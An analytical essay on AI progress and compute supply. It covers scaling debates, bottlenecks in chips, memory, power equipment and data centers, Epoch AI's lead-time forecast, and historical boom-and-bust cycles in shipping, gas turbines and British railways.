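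Better evidence exists but isn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR publicly concluded that it saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. If that is right, Anthropic was not in a phase when either input was severely short.

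### Sutskever's prediction after a year

AI labs don't seem to have turned away from scaling in the year since Sutskever announced a new age of research. They kept adding compute, and as far as outsiders can tell, many of the gains in math and coding came from reinforcement learning, which labs were already scaling up when he spoke. His claim that a hundredfold increase in scale wouldn't transform AI remains untested.

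His view that something is still missing has better support. Newsroom America reports that models do much worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such tasks because nobody can check the answers automatically.

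That gap may be closing without a new principle. A year ago, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests. It now rates newer ones, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". If models keep improving with roughly the current methods, Amodei's view will look better than Sutskever's. A breakthrough from SSI would be strong evidence for Sutskever's view. Globes reported in August that the company had raised $7 billion and might be close to presenting its product (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

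In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks Sutskever was right but "early". In recent years, Lambert says, the best researchers have been those who could get their ideas working on complicated computer systems. Coding agents now do more of that engineering, so good ideas are becoming worth more than the skill to implement them. If so, engineering labor was the scarce input, and a theory that includes only ideas and chips would leave out the main change of 2026.

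### How much the dates depend on who draws them

The phases of AI history begin and end in different years depending on what people measure.

| Basis | Dividing dates |
|---|---|
| Funding and sales | 1973, 1980, 1987 |
| Growth of training compute (Sevilla and colleagues) | About 2010, late 2015 |
| What most labs worked on (Sutskever) | 2012, 2020, 2025 |
| Ideas versus engineering skill (Lambert) | When deep learning took off, about 2026 |
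| Speed of improvement on tests (Epoch AI) | 2024 |

Sevilla and colleagues date one shift to 2010, because training compute had doubled only about every 20 months before then, and another to 2015, because companies then began training some models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. By their dating, large-scale training predates the transformer.

The start of the age of scaling is especially debatable. It could be 2017, when the transformer made larger models practical, 2020, when OpenAI published its scaling laws, or late 2022, when ChatGPT led investors to spend much more. A 2017 start places the transformer, the most important idea of the period, in the age of scaling, while a late 2022 start places GPT-3 and Chinchilla's correction to the scaling laws in the age of research.

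## How chips, power and construction limit the growth of computing power

An AI company can't use a chip until it has memory, a server, a building and electricity to go with it. Separate industries supply these, with lead times from a few months to about five years. When one industry catches up with demand, another becomes the limit, so compute can stay scarce for years even if no single shortage lasts that long.

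### From the chip factory to the power plant

NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD design most AI chips, but all four depend on one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. TSMC etches circuits onto silicon wafers to make the logic, the part of a chip that does the calculations. The finest circuits require machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build.

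The logic chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data and feeds it to the chip very quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the logic chip and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Those times apply only when TSMC has spare capacity. Adding capacity takes about two years, because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine, and TSMC then has to install it and learn to run it with few defects.

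Finished chips go into servers, along with ordinary processors, storage drives and networking equipment. The servers go into data centers, the largest of which take less than two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

A large site usually draws its electricity from high-voltage lines. The local utility has to approve the connection and may have to build new lines or a substation, so the wait varies a lot by location. The site also needs transformers, which lower the voltage, and switchgear, the switches and breakers that protect the equipment.

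The average wait for a large power transformer was 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. This figure is often quoted but is more than a year old. The wait had just fallen by 10 weeks. It was 143 weeks for the transformers that raise the voltage at power plants, and 44 weeks for switchgear. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times* put the average for transformers at only about 50 weeks in 2021. In May 2026, pv magazine (2026) cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, but that is a maximum and doesn't show that the average has risen.

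Power Magazine attributes the demand for transformers to data centers, new power plants and grid modernization. US factories can't keep up, and imports were expected to cover 80% of large high-voltage transformers in 2025, according to *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025).

Gas turbines can take even longer. In April 2025, GE Vernova was promising 2028 delivery for new orders, according to Energy Connects' *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers*. By July 2026, most new customers had to wait until 2031. The company expected that by the end of 2026 it would be mostly sold out through 2030 and would have sold more than half of its 2031 production, according to GE Vernova's *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026).

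GE Vernova's orders and production plans support that date. The company had 116 gigawatts of turbines under contract. It planned to make turbines at a rate of 20 gigawatts a year in 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output rises evenly between those years, it will make about 113 gigawatts from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, slightly less than it has under contract. Some customers may drop out, since 63 of the 116 gigawatts are reservations rather than firm orders. But the company shipped only 3 gigawatts in the second quarter, so it could also fall behind its plan.

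The 2031 date doesn't apply to every manufacturer. S&P Global reported that Siemens Energy had no free production slots until its 2028 financial year, but still had some for 2029 and 2030. Utility Dive says all three main manufacturers, including Mitsubishi, are taking reservations four to five years ahead.

### Why the scarcest link sets the pace

These inputs are poor substitutes for one another. A chip is useless without memory, and extra electrical transformers can't make up for missing chips. In the production function described earlier, the elasticity of substitution between these inputs would be close to zero.

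Suppose the suppliers of each link can support the following numbers of new AI chips in a year, in millions.

| Link | At first | Memory doubles | Powered buildings double too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Packaging | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Memory | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Powered buildings | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| **Usable chips** | **10** | **11** | **12** |

At first, memory limits the total to 10 million usable chips. When memory makers double their output, the total rises by only 10%, because there are enough powered buildings for just 11 million chips. Doubling the buildings as well raises the total to 12 million, a fifth more than at the start, and packaging then becomes the limit.

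If the supply of one input, such as chips or power, keeps growing more slowly than the rest, that input will eventually become the scarcest, however plentiful it was at the start. Suppliers of the other inputs then have capacity they can't sell, which is one reason they hesitate to expand.

### How the shortage has moved since 2023

In 2023, finished GPUs were the scarce item. The investor Tunguz (2026) recalls in *The AI Bullwhip* that the price of renting a single H100 rose above $9 an hour after ChatGPT came out.

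By late 2024, chip packaging was the main limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD together used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, and the shortage eased during 2025.

Memory then became the tightest constraint. In the second half of 2025, the same four companies used almost the entire supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), partly because newer chips need much more of it. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The four companies' spending on chip components rose by about $30 billion from 2024 to 2025, and memory accounted for around $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have offered to pay for new production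 lines at SK Hynix.

Other server parts have run short as well. Tunguz dates the shortage of ordinary processors to late 2025 and that of hard disks to 2026. He describes shortages moving from one part to the next, with years between them.

By mid-2026, much of the worry was about buildings and electricity. Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, cites the cancellation of Digital Gateway, a huge data center project in Virginia, as a sign that land, power and local support may now matter as much as chips. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*, reports a similar concern.

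The brokerage Jefferies estimated that 8.9 gigawatts of data center capacity were operational in 2025, against demand for 21.1 gigawatts, according to *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (2026). The 8.9 gigawatts probably include only capacity that opened that year, because AI data centers alone already had tens of gigawatts. Jefferies attributed the gap to shortages of labor, equipment and power. Its estimate of demand is less reliable than its estimate of supply, since companies may want less capacity once they see the cost.

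It is hard to tell whether buildings have overtaken memory as the limit on computing power. Companies publish little about how many finished chips are sitting in warehouses, which would happen if buildings were the limit, or how many powered halls are empty, which would happen if memory still were. The price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, which shows that usable compute was scarce but not which part of the supply chain caused the shortage.

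The main limit also depends on the place. In China it is chips, because US export controls block most purchases of the best ones. Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. In parts of Virginia, a company that already has chips may be unable to get permission to build a data center for them.

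### Epoch AI's lead-time model

In 2025, Epoch AI used delays like these to forecast that the growth of compute would slow. It estimated how long a lab needs for a project at each scale, from planning a new model to deploying it.

| What the lab needs | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
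| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The estimates in the middle rows are the least certain. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four to five years. The model's estimate for chip factories is based partly on TSMC's plant in Arizona, where construction alone should take about three years.

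Together, the estimates suggest that lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. Investors are unsure how well larger models will pay, and few would fund a thousandfold expansion at once, so Epoch AI expects them to expand in steps and see what each step earns before deciding on the next. As projects get larger, investors have to wait longer for that information.

The forecast starts with OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was growing that stock about 2.2-fold a year. Reaching a trillion dollars requires 67-fold growth, which takes log 67 / log 2.2, or about 5.3 years. Without longer lead times, OpenAI would get there in late 2030.

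A 67-fold increase equals 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would move the date only to 2032. Epoch AI forecasts a longer delay because each expansion starts late and then takes longer itself, so the delays accumulate. A simple calculation reproduces this result by assuming that each 2.2-fold step takes a year plus the lead time added by earlier steps.

| Value of compute | Constant lead times | Growing lead times |
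|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| $160 billion | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | Late 2030 | Late 2034 |

This is close to Epoch AI's own date of about 2035. It also shows that the forecast depends heavily on investors waiting for one project to finish before they pay for the next. If they order new capacity while the previous project is still under construction, most of the delay disappears.

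Epoch AI acknowledged other weaknesses. Investors might be able to learn what they need to know before a data center opens, through better tests of AI's economic value. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government in a hurry could avoid some delays by spending more. Lead times might also grow by only four months per tenfold increase, in which case the calculation above gives early 2032.

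### What has happened since the forecast

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than it did in 2023, but this is weak evidence about the forecast because most of the slowdown came before it. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. That drop followed an unusual surge in orders for NVIDIA's H100. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant, and may only reflect a pause before sales of NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin, appear in its accounts.

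Growth in compute spending has sped up at the leading labs. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, well above the 2.2-fold growth that the forecast started from. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Construction hasn't slowed either. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year.

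Investors evidently didn't wait the way the model assumed they would. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts, long before its earlier orders had all arrived. Labs also rent most of their compute from cloud companies, which had begun building years earlier. A lab can therefore spend tens of billions of dollars without waiting the full lead time itself.

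It is too early to reject the forecast, though. With growing lead times, the stock of compute reaches $73 billion only a few months later than it would otherwise, and the large delays come in the 2030s. Present growth rates also can't last long. If OpenAI's compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026 tripled every year, it would reach a trillion dollars in early 2029, about as much as the world was spending on AI chips and data centers in 2026.

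### Ways around a scarce link

AI companies can sometimes take supplies from other industries. In 2025 the four big chip designers used only about 12% of the world's leading-edge logic. Most of it went into phones, computers and networking equipment, so they could get more by outbidding those customers. They couldn't do this with packaging or HBM, since they were already using over 90% of both. If AI's use of wafers grew 2.5-fold a year, it would equal today's entire output of leading-edge logic in a little over two years. Epoch AI already expects a tighter supply as Rubin chips move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process.

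A company that can't get a grid connection can generate power on its own site, but it then needs turbines. Data centers account for about 20% of GE Vernova's contracts, or about 23 gigawatts over nearly five years. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and hopes to have more than 10 in 2027.

Smaller turbines adapted from jet engines are another option, and GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026. But they cost more per unit of power, and a site that makes its own electricity still needs switchgear and usually transformers. GE Vernova is developing transformers based on electronics. The first, a five-megawatt prototype, is due to reach a cloud company in late 2026. A one-gigawatt site would need 200 of that size.

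More efficient chips get more computing out of the same power supply. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, though its own example implies just over 30%, with NVIDIA's 2024 B200 doing about three times as much work per watt as the 2020 A100. The trend for single sites fits the higher figure. The record power capacity of a single site doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year, while record computing capacity grows 3.3-fold, about 1.4 times as much.

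More efficient chips slow the growth in power demand but don't stop it. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, growing compute 2.5-fold a year still requires the power supply to grow about 1.8-fold a year, which would take it from 30 gigawatts to nearly 100 in two years. Chips have also become cheaper per calculation at about the same rate as they have become more efficient, so a company that doubles its spending on chips roughly doubles its need for electricity. Some past efficiency gains came from using fewer bits for each number in AI calculations, but chips have already gone from 32 bits to often 8 or even 4, which leaves little room to go lower. New chips can also make other shortages worse, as the B300 did for memory.

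Labs can also make training runs larger by moving existing chips from other work. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast allowed for such shifts to keep training runs growing fivefold a year for one or two more years, even if a lab's total compute grew more slowly. But a lab that already uses a quarter of its chips for training can increase that share at most fourfold, which would leave none for experiments or customers.

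Labs can also take compute from other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller AI developers and other cloud customers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025.

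This explains how the two labs can outgrow the chip supply, and why they can't do so forever. Suppose they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in about five years. If other frontier labs grow as fast, the spare compute runs out sooner.

After that, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To sustain fourfold annual growth, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers each year, starting from about a trillion dollars. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Raising money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, at least for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

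Slower growth in compute wouldn't stop AI progress, because labs could still add chips each year and find better ways to use them.

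## Why investment in slow-to-build capacity overshoots

When capacity takes years to build, companies have to order it before they know what it will earn. Many judge by the current price, which is high because capacity is short. By the time the new capacity opens, there may be too much of it. After a bust, companies may make the opposite mistake and build too little.

### The cobweb model

The simplest explanation is the *cobweb model*, which the economist Nicholas Kaldor named in 1934. Producers decide how much to supply one period ahead, assuming the current price will last. When the price is high, they order a lot of new capacity, which all arrives a period later and pushes the price down. They then order too little.

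Suppose buyers want Q = 100 − P units at a price of P, and producers supply Q = 0.8 × last period's price. Supply and demand balance at a price of about 55.6. Then an accident cuts supply to 30 units, and the price jumps to 70. Next period, producers supply 56 units, which buyers will take only at a price of 44. The table continues the example and repeats it with 1.2 in place of 0.8.

| Period | Supply (0.8) | Price (0.8) | Supply (1.2) | Price (1.2) |
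|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| 1 | 56 | 44 | 84 | 16 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 64.8 | 19.2 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 51.8 | 48.2 | 97.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 38.5 | 61.5 | 3.6 | 96.4 |

With a factor of 0.8, the price's distance from the balance shrinks by a fifth each period, so the market settles. With 1.2, the distance grows by a fifth each period, and by period 5 the formula gives a negative price. The swings grow when supply responds to price more strongly than demand does. If buyers want much more at a slightly lower price, a small price cut clears a surplus. Compute buyers may behave this way, since labs often have more experiments than chips to run them on.

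In the model, producers never learn from their mistakes. Ronald Coase and R. F. Fowler objected in 1935 that pig farmers consider several years of prices, which would make the swings smaller. In 1989, C. P. Wellford tested the model with groups of five people who traded for 30 periods. Even in markets designed to be unstable, prices moved toward equilibrium instead of swinging ever more widely. But prices varied more in those markets than in the stable ones, so people's mistakes still affected them.

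### Why real cycles are longer and larger

In the cobweb model, producers choose their whole supply afresh each period. A shipowner can't do that, because a ship bought in a boom is still there in the bust. If 4% of a fleet wears out each year and demand doesn't grow, a 20% excess takes about four and a half years to disappear, even if nobody orders another ship. The same excess of equipment that wears out at 20% a year would disappear in about ten months.

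Long lead times let orders pile up. Suppose an industry is short of 10 units, each unit takes three years to build, and companies order 10 units every year while the price is high. The price stays high until the first units arrive, by which time the companies have ordered 30. They could avoid this by counting the units already on order, but each company would need to know what its rivals had ordered.

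Debt lets companies build more during a boom but leaves them weaker afterwards. A company that buys $100 million of equipment with an $80 million loan loses its entire stake if the equipment's value falls by a fifth. It still owes interest, so it will usually keep selling at any price that covers its running costs, which keeps prices low. Lenders who have lost money may then refuse to fund good projects, which can cause the next shortage.

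Buyers may also order more than they need when supply is short. Suppose they want 100 machines in total, but factories can make only 60 and give every buyer the same fraction of its order. Buyers who expect to receive 60% of what they ask for will order 167 machines to get 100. If they all do this, each receives only 36% of its order and has a reason to order even more. If a manufacturer expands to make 167 machines, buyers will cancel 67 of the orders once they have enough.

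This may be happening with gas turbines. McDonnell (2025), in *Big gas turbine manufacturers aren't ready to bet on the AI boom*, reports that Bill Newsom, the head of Mitsubishi Power Americas, thinks technology companies are holding places in the queue by ordering turbines they won't need. Newsom knows his customers, but he was also explaining why his company planned to expand less than they wanted. He didn't estimate how many orders were surplus.

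### Heavy ordering and poor returns in shipping

Dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as iron ore, coal and grain, are useful for studying overshoot because their rents, orders and used prices are well recorded. A new ship takes 18 to 36 months to build and lasts about 25 years. In 2001, a five-year-old Panamax, a common size of ship, cost $14 million and rented for $5,325 a day. By December 2007, a Panamax of the same age cost $89 million and rented for $61,000 a day. Ships on order rose from under 10% of the existing fleet in 2001 to over 75% in August 2008. By 2011, rents and prices had nearly returned to their 2001 levels.

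Greenwood and Hanson (2013) found in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* that during booms, investors overpay for ships and order too many of them. Using monthly data for 1976 to 2011 from the ship broker Clarkson, they calculated what an investor would have earned by buying a five-year-old Panamax ship, renting it out and later selling it, and tested whether conditions at the time of purchase predicted that return. The journal version (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) reports the same main finding.

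Heavy ordering of ships predicted poor returns. When the past year's net orders were one standard deviation higher relative to the fleet, returns were 11.2 percentage points lower over the next year and 15.2 points lower over the next two years. These effects are large, since ships earned an average of only 6% a year more than safe government bonds. High rents and high ship prices also predicted poor returns. When prices peaked in November 2007, the relationship between prices and returns implied a return of −41% relative to bonds over the next year. The actual return was −75%. Both are logarithmic returns, so a buyer ended the year with about 47% of what the same money would have become in bonds.

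The order records start in 1996, so that result depends heavily on the boom of the 2000s. Greenwood and Hanson found the same pattern over the longer period using deliveries and scrapping instead of orders. The links between returns and both rents and prices also held when they left out 2006 to 2010.

Unusually low risk doesn't seem to explain the low returns on ships bought during booms. Rents and ship prices became more volatile after booms, so investors should have demanded higher returns. Ship returns also had little connection with the stock market. Greenwood and Hanson therefore think owners made two kinds of mistake.

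Owners made two mistakes. The first was to expect high demand to last too long. In the model, half of a jump in demand disappears in just under two years, but owners behave as if this takes just over three. The second was *competition neglect*, or underestimating how much rivals will build. Owners in the model anticipate only about half of their rivals' response to a change in demand. In the cobweb model, which is the extreme case, they anticipate none of it.

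The model fits the data better with both mistakes than with either alone. Its error score, where lower is better, was 107 with no mistakes, 68 with overestimated demand alone, 60 with competition neglect alone and 46 with both. The evidence for the mistakes is indirect, though, because nobody asked owners what they expected.

A shipping slump in the 1980s suggests how competition neglect works. Rents were low in 1983, and many owners ordered ships because they expected trade to recover. Trade did recover in 1984, but so many new ships arrived that rents barely rose, and the slump lasted until mid-1986. The owners had predicted demand correctly but still lost out because too many of them had ordered ships.

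AI companies may be less prone to this mistake. Hundreds of firms own dry bulk ships, and the average firm has only five. A few hyperscalers, by contrast, do much of the spending on AI data centers and publish their spending plans, so each can see roughly what its rivals are building. But they may still build too much if each expects to win customers from the others.

### A model of boom and bust without forecasting mistakes

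Cycles can also arise in a model where nobody forecasts anything. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, describe a market with three equations, where x is supply, y is unmet demand and z is investment:

- Rate of change of x = b·z − d·x
- Rate of change of y = r·y·(1 − y/u) − α·x·y
- Rate of change of z = α·x·y − c·z

Investment adds to supply, and existing supply decays at rate d. Demand grows toward the market size, u, but falls as supply satisfies it. The term α·x·y represents sales, which require both supply and demand. Sales attract investment, which otherwise fades at rate c.

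The market's behavior depends on α. At the values Roman and Bertolotti chose for the other parameters, supply disappears if α is below 0.001, because sales attract too little investment. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market stabilizes. Above about 0.005, it goes through regular booms and busts. High sales attract so much investment that supply uses up the demand, sales collapse, and investment dries up until demand recovers.

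Roman and Bertolotti interpret this to mean that too much investment makes a market unstable. But for simplicity they used the same α for how quickly supply satisfies demand and how strongly sales attract investment, so the equations don't isolate the effect of investment.

They then connected ten technologies, each with five neighbors on average. Demand for one technology enlarges the market for its neighbors, at a speed called the diffusion rate. With α at 0.001, the system settles down if the diffusion rate is 0.001, but becomes chaotic if it is 0.005. In the chaotic case, booms and busts generally get larger until demand collapses to zero.

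Roman and Bertolotti didn't estimate any of these parameters from AI data, which so far contain only growth. They compared the shapes of their curves with charts of progress in computer chips and language models, and with sales of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are tradable digital certificates. NFT sales have irregular booms and busts like those in the model, but NFTs take almost no time to create, so the resemblance is weak evidence about data centers.

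The model also can't show how long an AI cycle would last. At the value of α where regular cycles begin, the equations imply a cycle of about 450 units of time, which is about 37 years if a unit is a month and less than 9 years if it is a week. Roman and Bertolotti say that their model isn't meant to predict dates and that a new AI winter is plausible but not inevitable. The model is better evidence that such cycles are possible than that AI is heading for one.

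### Gas turbine makers after two busts

Gas turbine makers have made both mistakes. In the late 1990s, independent power companies in the United States rushed to build gas-fired plants. Annual turbine sales exceeded 60 gigawatts, compared with a peak of 9 to 10 gigawatts in the mid-1980s, according to *Footnote to History*, from the RICHES archive at the University of Central Florida. Manufacturers rationed their factory space and required non-refundable deposits.

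By December 2001, GE's 20 largest customers, which accounted for 70% of demand, had asked to reschedule deliveries for the next three years, as Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001) reported. In July 2002, GE (2002) predicted that its US orders and shipments would fall by at least 80% within two years and announced 2,500 job cuts. Yet its total sales peaked that year because its factories were still filling old orders. GE sold 323 large gas turbines in 2002, 175 in 2003 and 122 in 2004, according to a later company filing.

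Sales of equipment can fall this sharply even if people keep using more electricity. Suppose a country has 1,000 gigawatts of power plants, replaces 2% of them each year and needs 10% more capacity. It buys 120 gigawatts. If growth slows to 5%, it buys 70, or 42% less. Companies that make equipment for AI data centers face the same risk.

A second bust followed in the late 2010s. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Global gas turbine orders could be down by 14% in 2018* reported that GE planned to cut 12,000 jobs and was preparing for a world market as small as 30 gigawatts.

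These busts made manufacturers cautious when AI companies began ordering turbines. Orders in the Americas grew fivefold between 2023 and 2024, and turbine prices tripled within a few years. McDonnell reports that in March 2025 Mitsubishi still planned to raise production by only about 30%, and no large manufacturer had announced a new factory. Tim Holt, a board member at Siemens Energy, told him that the memory of at least two boom-and-bust cycles was "still in the DNA".

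That caution may have been reasonable for the manufacturers. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and will earn $150 million if the boom lasts but only $20 million if it ends. The factory is worth building only if the boom has more than about a 62% chance of lasting. Power companies and AI labs bear much of the cost of a shortage, so a decision that makes sense for a manufacturer can still leave others short of turbines. Newsom suggested that technology companies could sign long-term supply contracts, which would shift some of the manufacturers' risk to those companies.

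Memory of past busts is only part of the explanation. Manufacturers were also short of workers and specialized parts, and Siemens Energy was still recovering from costly breakdowns after expanding its wind turbine business too quickly. Market power may matter too. Three companies control about 66% of the world's gas turbine capacity, according to BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*. If one of them expands, it lowers the price of its own turbines, whereas an owner of five ships can add another with almost no effect on rents.

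Manufacturers soon became less cautious. Later in 2025, Mitsubishi decided to double its capacity within two years, Utility Dive reported. GE Vernova, formerly GE's power business, plans to increase production from about 55 heavy-duty turbines a year to as many as 80, according to *Gas Turbines Become Big Business* from the US National Association of Manufacturers. That is still far below the 323 that GE sold in 2002, though modern turbines are often much larger.

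By August 2026, Siemens Energy had a gas turbine backlog of 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi had one of 35 gigawatts (Jaffe 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts brings the total to 220 gigawatts, about five years of output at the capacity BloombergNEF gives for the three companies.

If all the announced expansions go ahead, the shortage of gas turbines could become a surplus. BloombergNEF expects the world's turbine manufacturing capacity to rise by more than half, to 102 gigawatts a year by 2030, while Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, expects an increase of only about 30%. Luckow also expects the world to add 96 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in 2030, but only about 60 a year after that. If BloombergNEF is right about capacity, factories could then make about 70% more than the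 world was adding. This comparison is rough because gas-fired plants often get part of their power from steam turbines, and some new gas turbines replace old ones. Shortages of blades and other parts could also keep output below assembly capacity.

### How quickly growing demand absorbs an excess

The damage from building too much depends on how fast demand grows. If capacity exceeds demand by 50% and stays fixed, demand has to grow by a factor of 1.5 to catch up. If demand grows by a factor of g each year, this takes log 1.5 / log g years. The table shows how long it takes for three levels of excess capacity.

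| Growth of demand | 20% excess | 50% excess | 100% excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1.9 years | 4.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% a year | 5 months | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2 months | 5 months | 9 months |

The last row matches the recent growth in sales of AI computing capacity. If demand kept growing at that rate, even a large excess would disappear within a year. In an industry that grows 10% a year, the same excess could bankrupt companies with large debts.

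But fast growth also leads companies to build much more, so the excess can be far larger if growth slows. Suppose data centers take two years to build, and companies order enough to meet demand that grows 2.5-fold a year. When the data centers open, capacity will be 6.25 times as high. If demand has grown by only 50% a year, it will be 2.25 times as high. Capacity will then exceed demand by 178%, and demand will take another two and a half years to catch up at that rate. In an industry that expected 10% growth, the excess after two years would be only 21% even if growth had stopped completely.

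Excess capacity disappears sooner when equipment wears out. If a fifth of the equipment in the AI example wears out each year and nobody replaces it, the excess is gone in about 20 months. But during those months, equipment makers would have almost no orders, even though demand for computing power was still growing 50% a year.

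## Railways and fiber-optic networks

Investors financed British railways in the 1840s, American railways around 1870 and fiber-optic networks in the late 1990s. The basic technology already existed in each case, but the networks opened before there was enough traffic to repay their cost. Although many investors lost heavily, people kept using the networks and later extended them, after a delay of about five years for the American railways.

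### Britain's railway boom

The first modern passenger railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. A smaller investment boom followed in the mid-1830s, and Britain's railways grew from 208 miles in 1833 to 2,044 in 1843, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). In early 1843, railways were limited mainly by a depression, cautious investors and a belief among informed people that the network was nearly finished, rather than by a lack of ideas or builders. Then the economy recovered, interest rates fell and railway traffic rose quickly.

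A company needed Parliament's permission to build a line, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) describes how companies raised the money. Promoters published a prospectus, and subscribers paid a 10% deposit on their shares and received a certificate they could sell. If Parliament approved the line, the company collected the rest in installments known as calls.

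Small deposits magnified gains and losses. Suppose a subscriber has paid £5 towards a share that will cost £50 in total. If investors expect the fully paid share to be worth £55, his partly paid share is worth £10, double what he paid. If they expect it to be worth £45, his partly paid share is worth nothing. Campbell (2013) argues in *Deriving the railway mania* that these deposits amplified the boom and let investors finance many lines at once, and that later calls for the remaining money pushed share prices down.

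The table shows the boom in Odlyzko's figures.

| Year | Miles approved | Miles open | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | £2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £1,918 |

British railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, Parliament's approvals of new lines in 1846, and spending in 1847. Construction usually began about a year after approval and took several more years. During the boom, engineers were so scarce that promoters woke engineering students at night to recruit them. In 1847 companies invested about £44 million in railways, 7.3% of Britain's GDP and more than twice its military spending. By 1852 they had built only a little more than half of the roughly 9,800 miles that Parliament approved between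 1844 and 1848.

Traffic grew more slowly than the track. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) reports that receipts at the ten largest railways rose 44% between 1847 and 1850, while mileage rose 110%. Receipts per mile therefore fell by almost a third, and dividends fell too. An index of railway shares lost 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had fallen from £120 to £20. Bad harvests and a financial crisis in 1847 also hurt the railways, so overbuilding doesn't explain the whole fall.

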